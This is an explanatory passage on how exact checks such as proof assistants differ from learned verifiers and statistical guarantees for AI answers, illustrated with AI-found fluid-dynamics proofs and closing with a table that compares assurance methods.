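An exact check can be easy even when finding the answer is hard. One problem that Xu and colleagues list is deciding whether any group of numbers in a set adds up to a given total. A set of 60 numbers has more than 10¹⁸ possible groups. If a model names a group, anyone can check the answer by adding up its numbers. But if the model answers that no such group exists, no known method can always check that quickly.

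A proof assistant, such as Lean, extends this kind of check to mathematical proofs. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps under the program's rules, whereas a learned step verifier estimates whether a step looks right. No program can correctly decide, in every case, whether a statement follows from a set of others in first-order logic, a standard formal language. But a program can search for a proof and report "not found" if it fails, which is another form of abstention.

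This exactness matters most when a system makes many attempts. Suppose a model tries to prove a theorem 10,000 times and succeeds one time in a thousand, producing about 10 correct proofs and 9,990 wrong ones. A learned verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs would pass about 100 of them, so more than nine in ten of the accepted proofs would be wrong. A proof assistant would reject every bad proof, so failed attempts would only use up computing time.

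A proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 shows how this divides the work. It solves a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", meaning that they produce infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours and that the proof is computer-checked. Nothing guaranteed that the agents' reasoning would be valid along the way, and they may have followed false leads, but the computer only had to check the finished proof.

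### What an exact check leaves open

A proof assistant certifies a theorem as written, which may not be the theorem its writer meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero, and a programmer represents balances as natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof that the balance is never negative, but only because natural numbers can't be negative, and the software could still let a customer with £3 withdraw £5.

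A correctly written theorem can also answer a different question from the one someone has in mind. The September proof allows an outside force, so it doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without one. In November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up without an outside force, also with a computer-checkable version. The mathematician Terence Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A checker can confirm both proofs, but a person has to read the assumptions to see which question each one answers.

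Reading them is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a theorem can take a few lines and its proof hundreds of pages. This makes the conditional guarantee useful in practice. The reader still has to trust the axioms and the checking program, so developers keep the part of the program that does the checking small.

Most questions that people ask a chatbot can't be formalised from start to finish. For example, a tenant in Scotland might ask for the last day to give notice before moving out on 31 August. A program can count back from that date without error, but the number of days to count comes from a web page. If the page describes English law, the date will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. The program can't check whether the page applies, whether it is up to date, or whether the model understood the question. Other questions, such as which of two job applicants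 to choose, have no fixed rule.

The table compares the methods by what they assure and how much they withhold.

| Method | What it assures | Conditions | Strength | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "I don't know" | No false statements | None | Unconditional | Every answer |
| Database and calculator, otherwise abstaining | Answers match the stored entries or the rules of arithmetic | The entries are true and the system reads the question correctly | Conditional | Every question outside the database and arithmetic |
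| Claim filtering | All remaining claims are right in at least a chosen share of answers | New questions and answers resemble the calibration ones, and the labels are right | Statistical, on average | About half the claims in biographies at an 80% target, and sometimes the whole answer |
| Sets of answers, as in TRAQ | The set contains a correct answer at least a chosen share of the time | Similar questions, the right passage in the top 20, and a correct answer among 30 samples | Statistical, on average | A single answer: at a 90% target, the user gets about 6 to 13 |
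| Limit on average risk, as in C-RAG | Average risk stays below a calculated limit | Similar questions, or a limited difference, and a measure of risk that reflects correctness | Statistical, with a stated confidence | Nothing, unless the operator withholds answers when the limit is too high |
| Program tests | Correct results on the inputs tested | The expected results are right | Conditional, for those inputs only | Programs that fail a test |
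| Proof assistant | The formal theorem follows from the axioms | The checker works and the theorem says what was meant | Conditional, without exceptions | Every question that nobody can formalise or prove |
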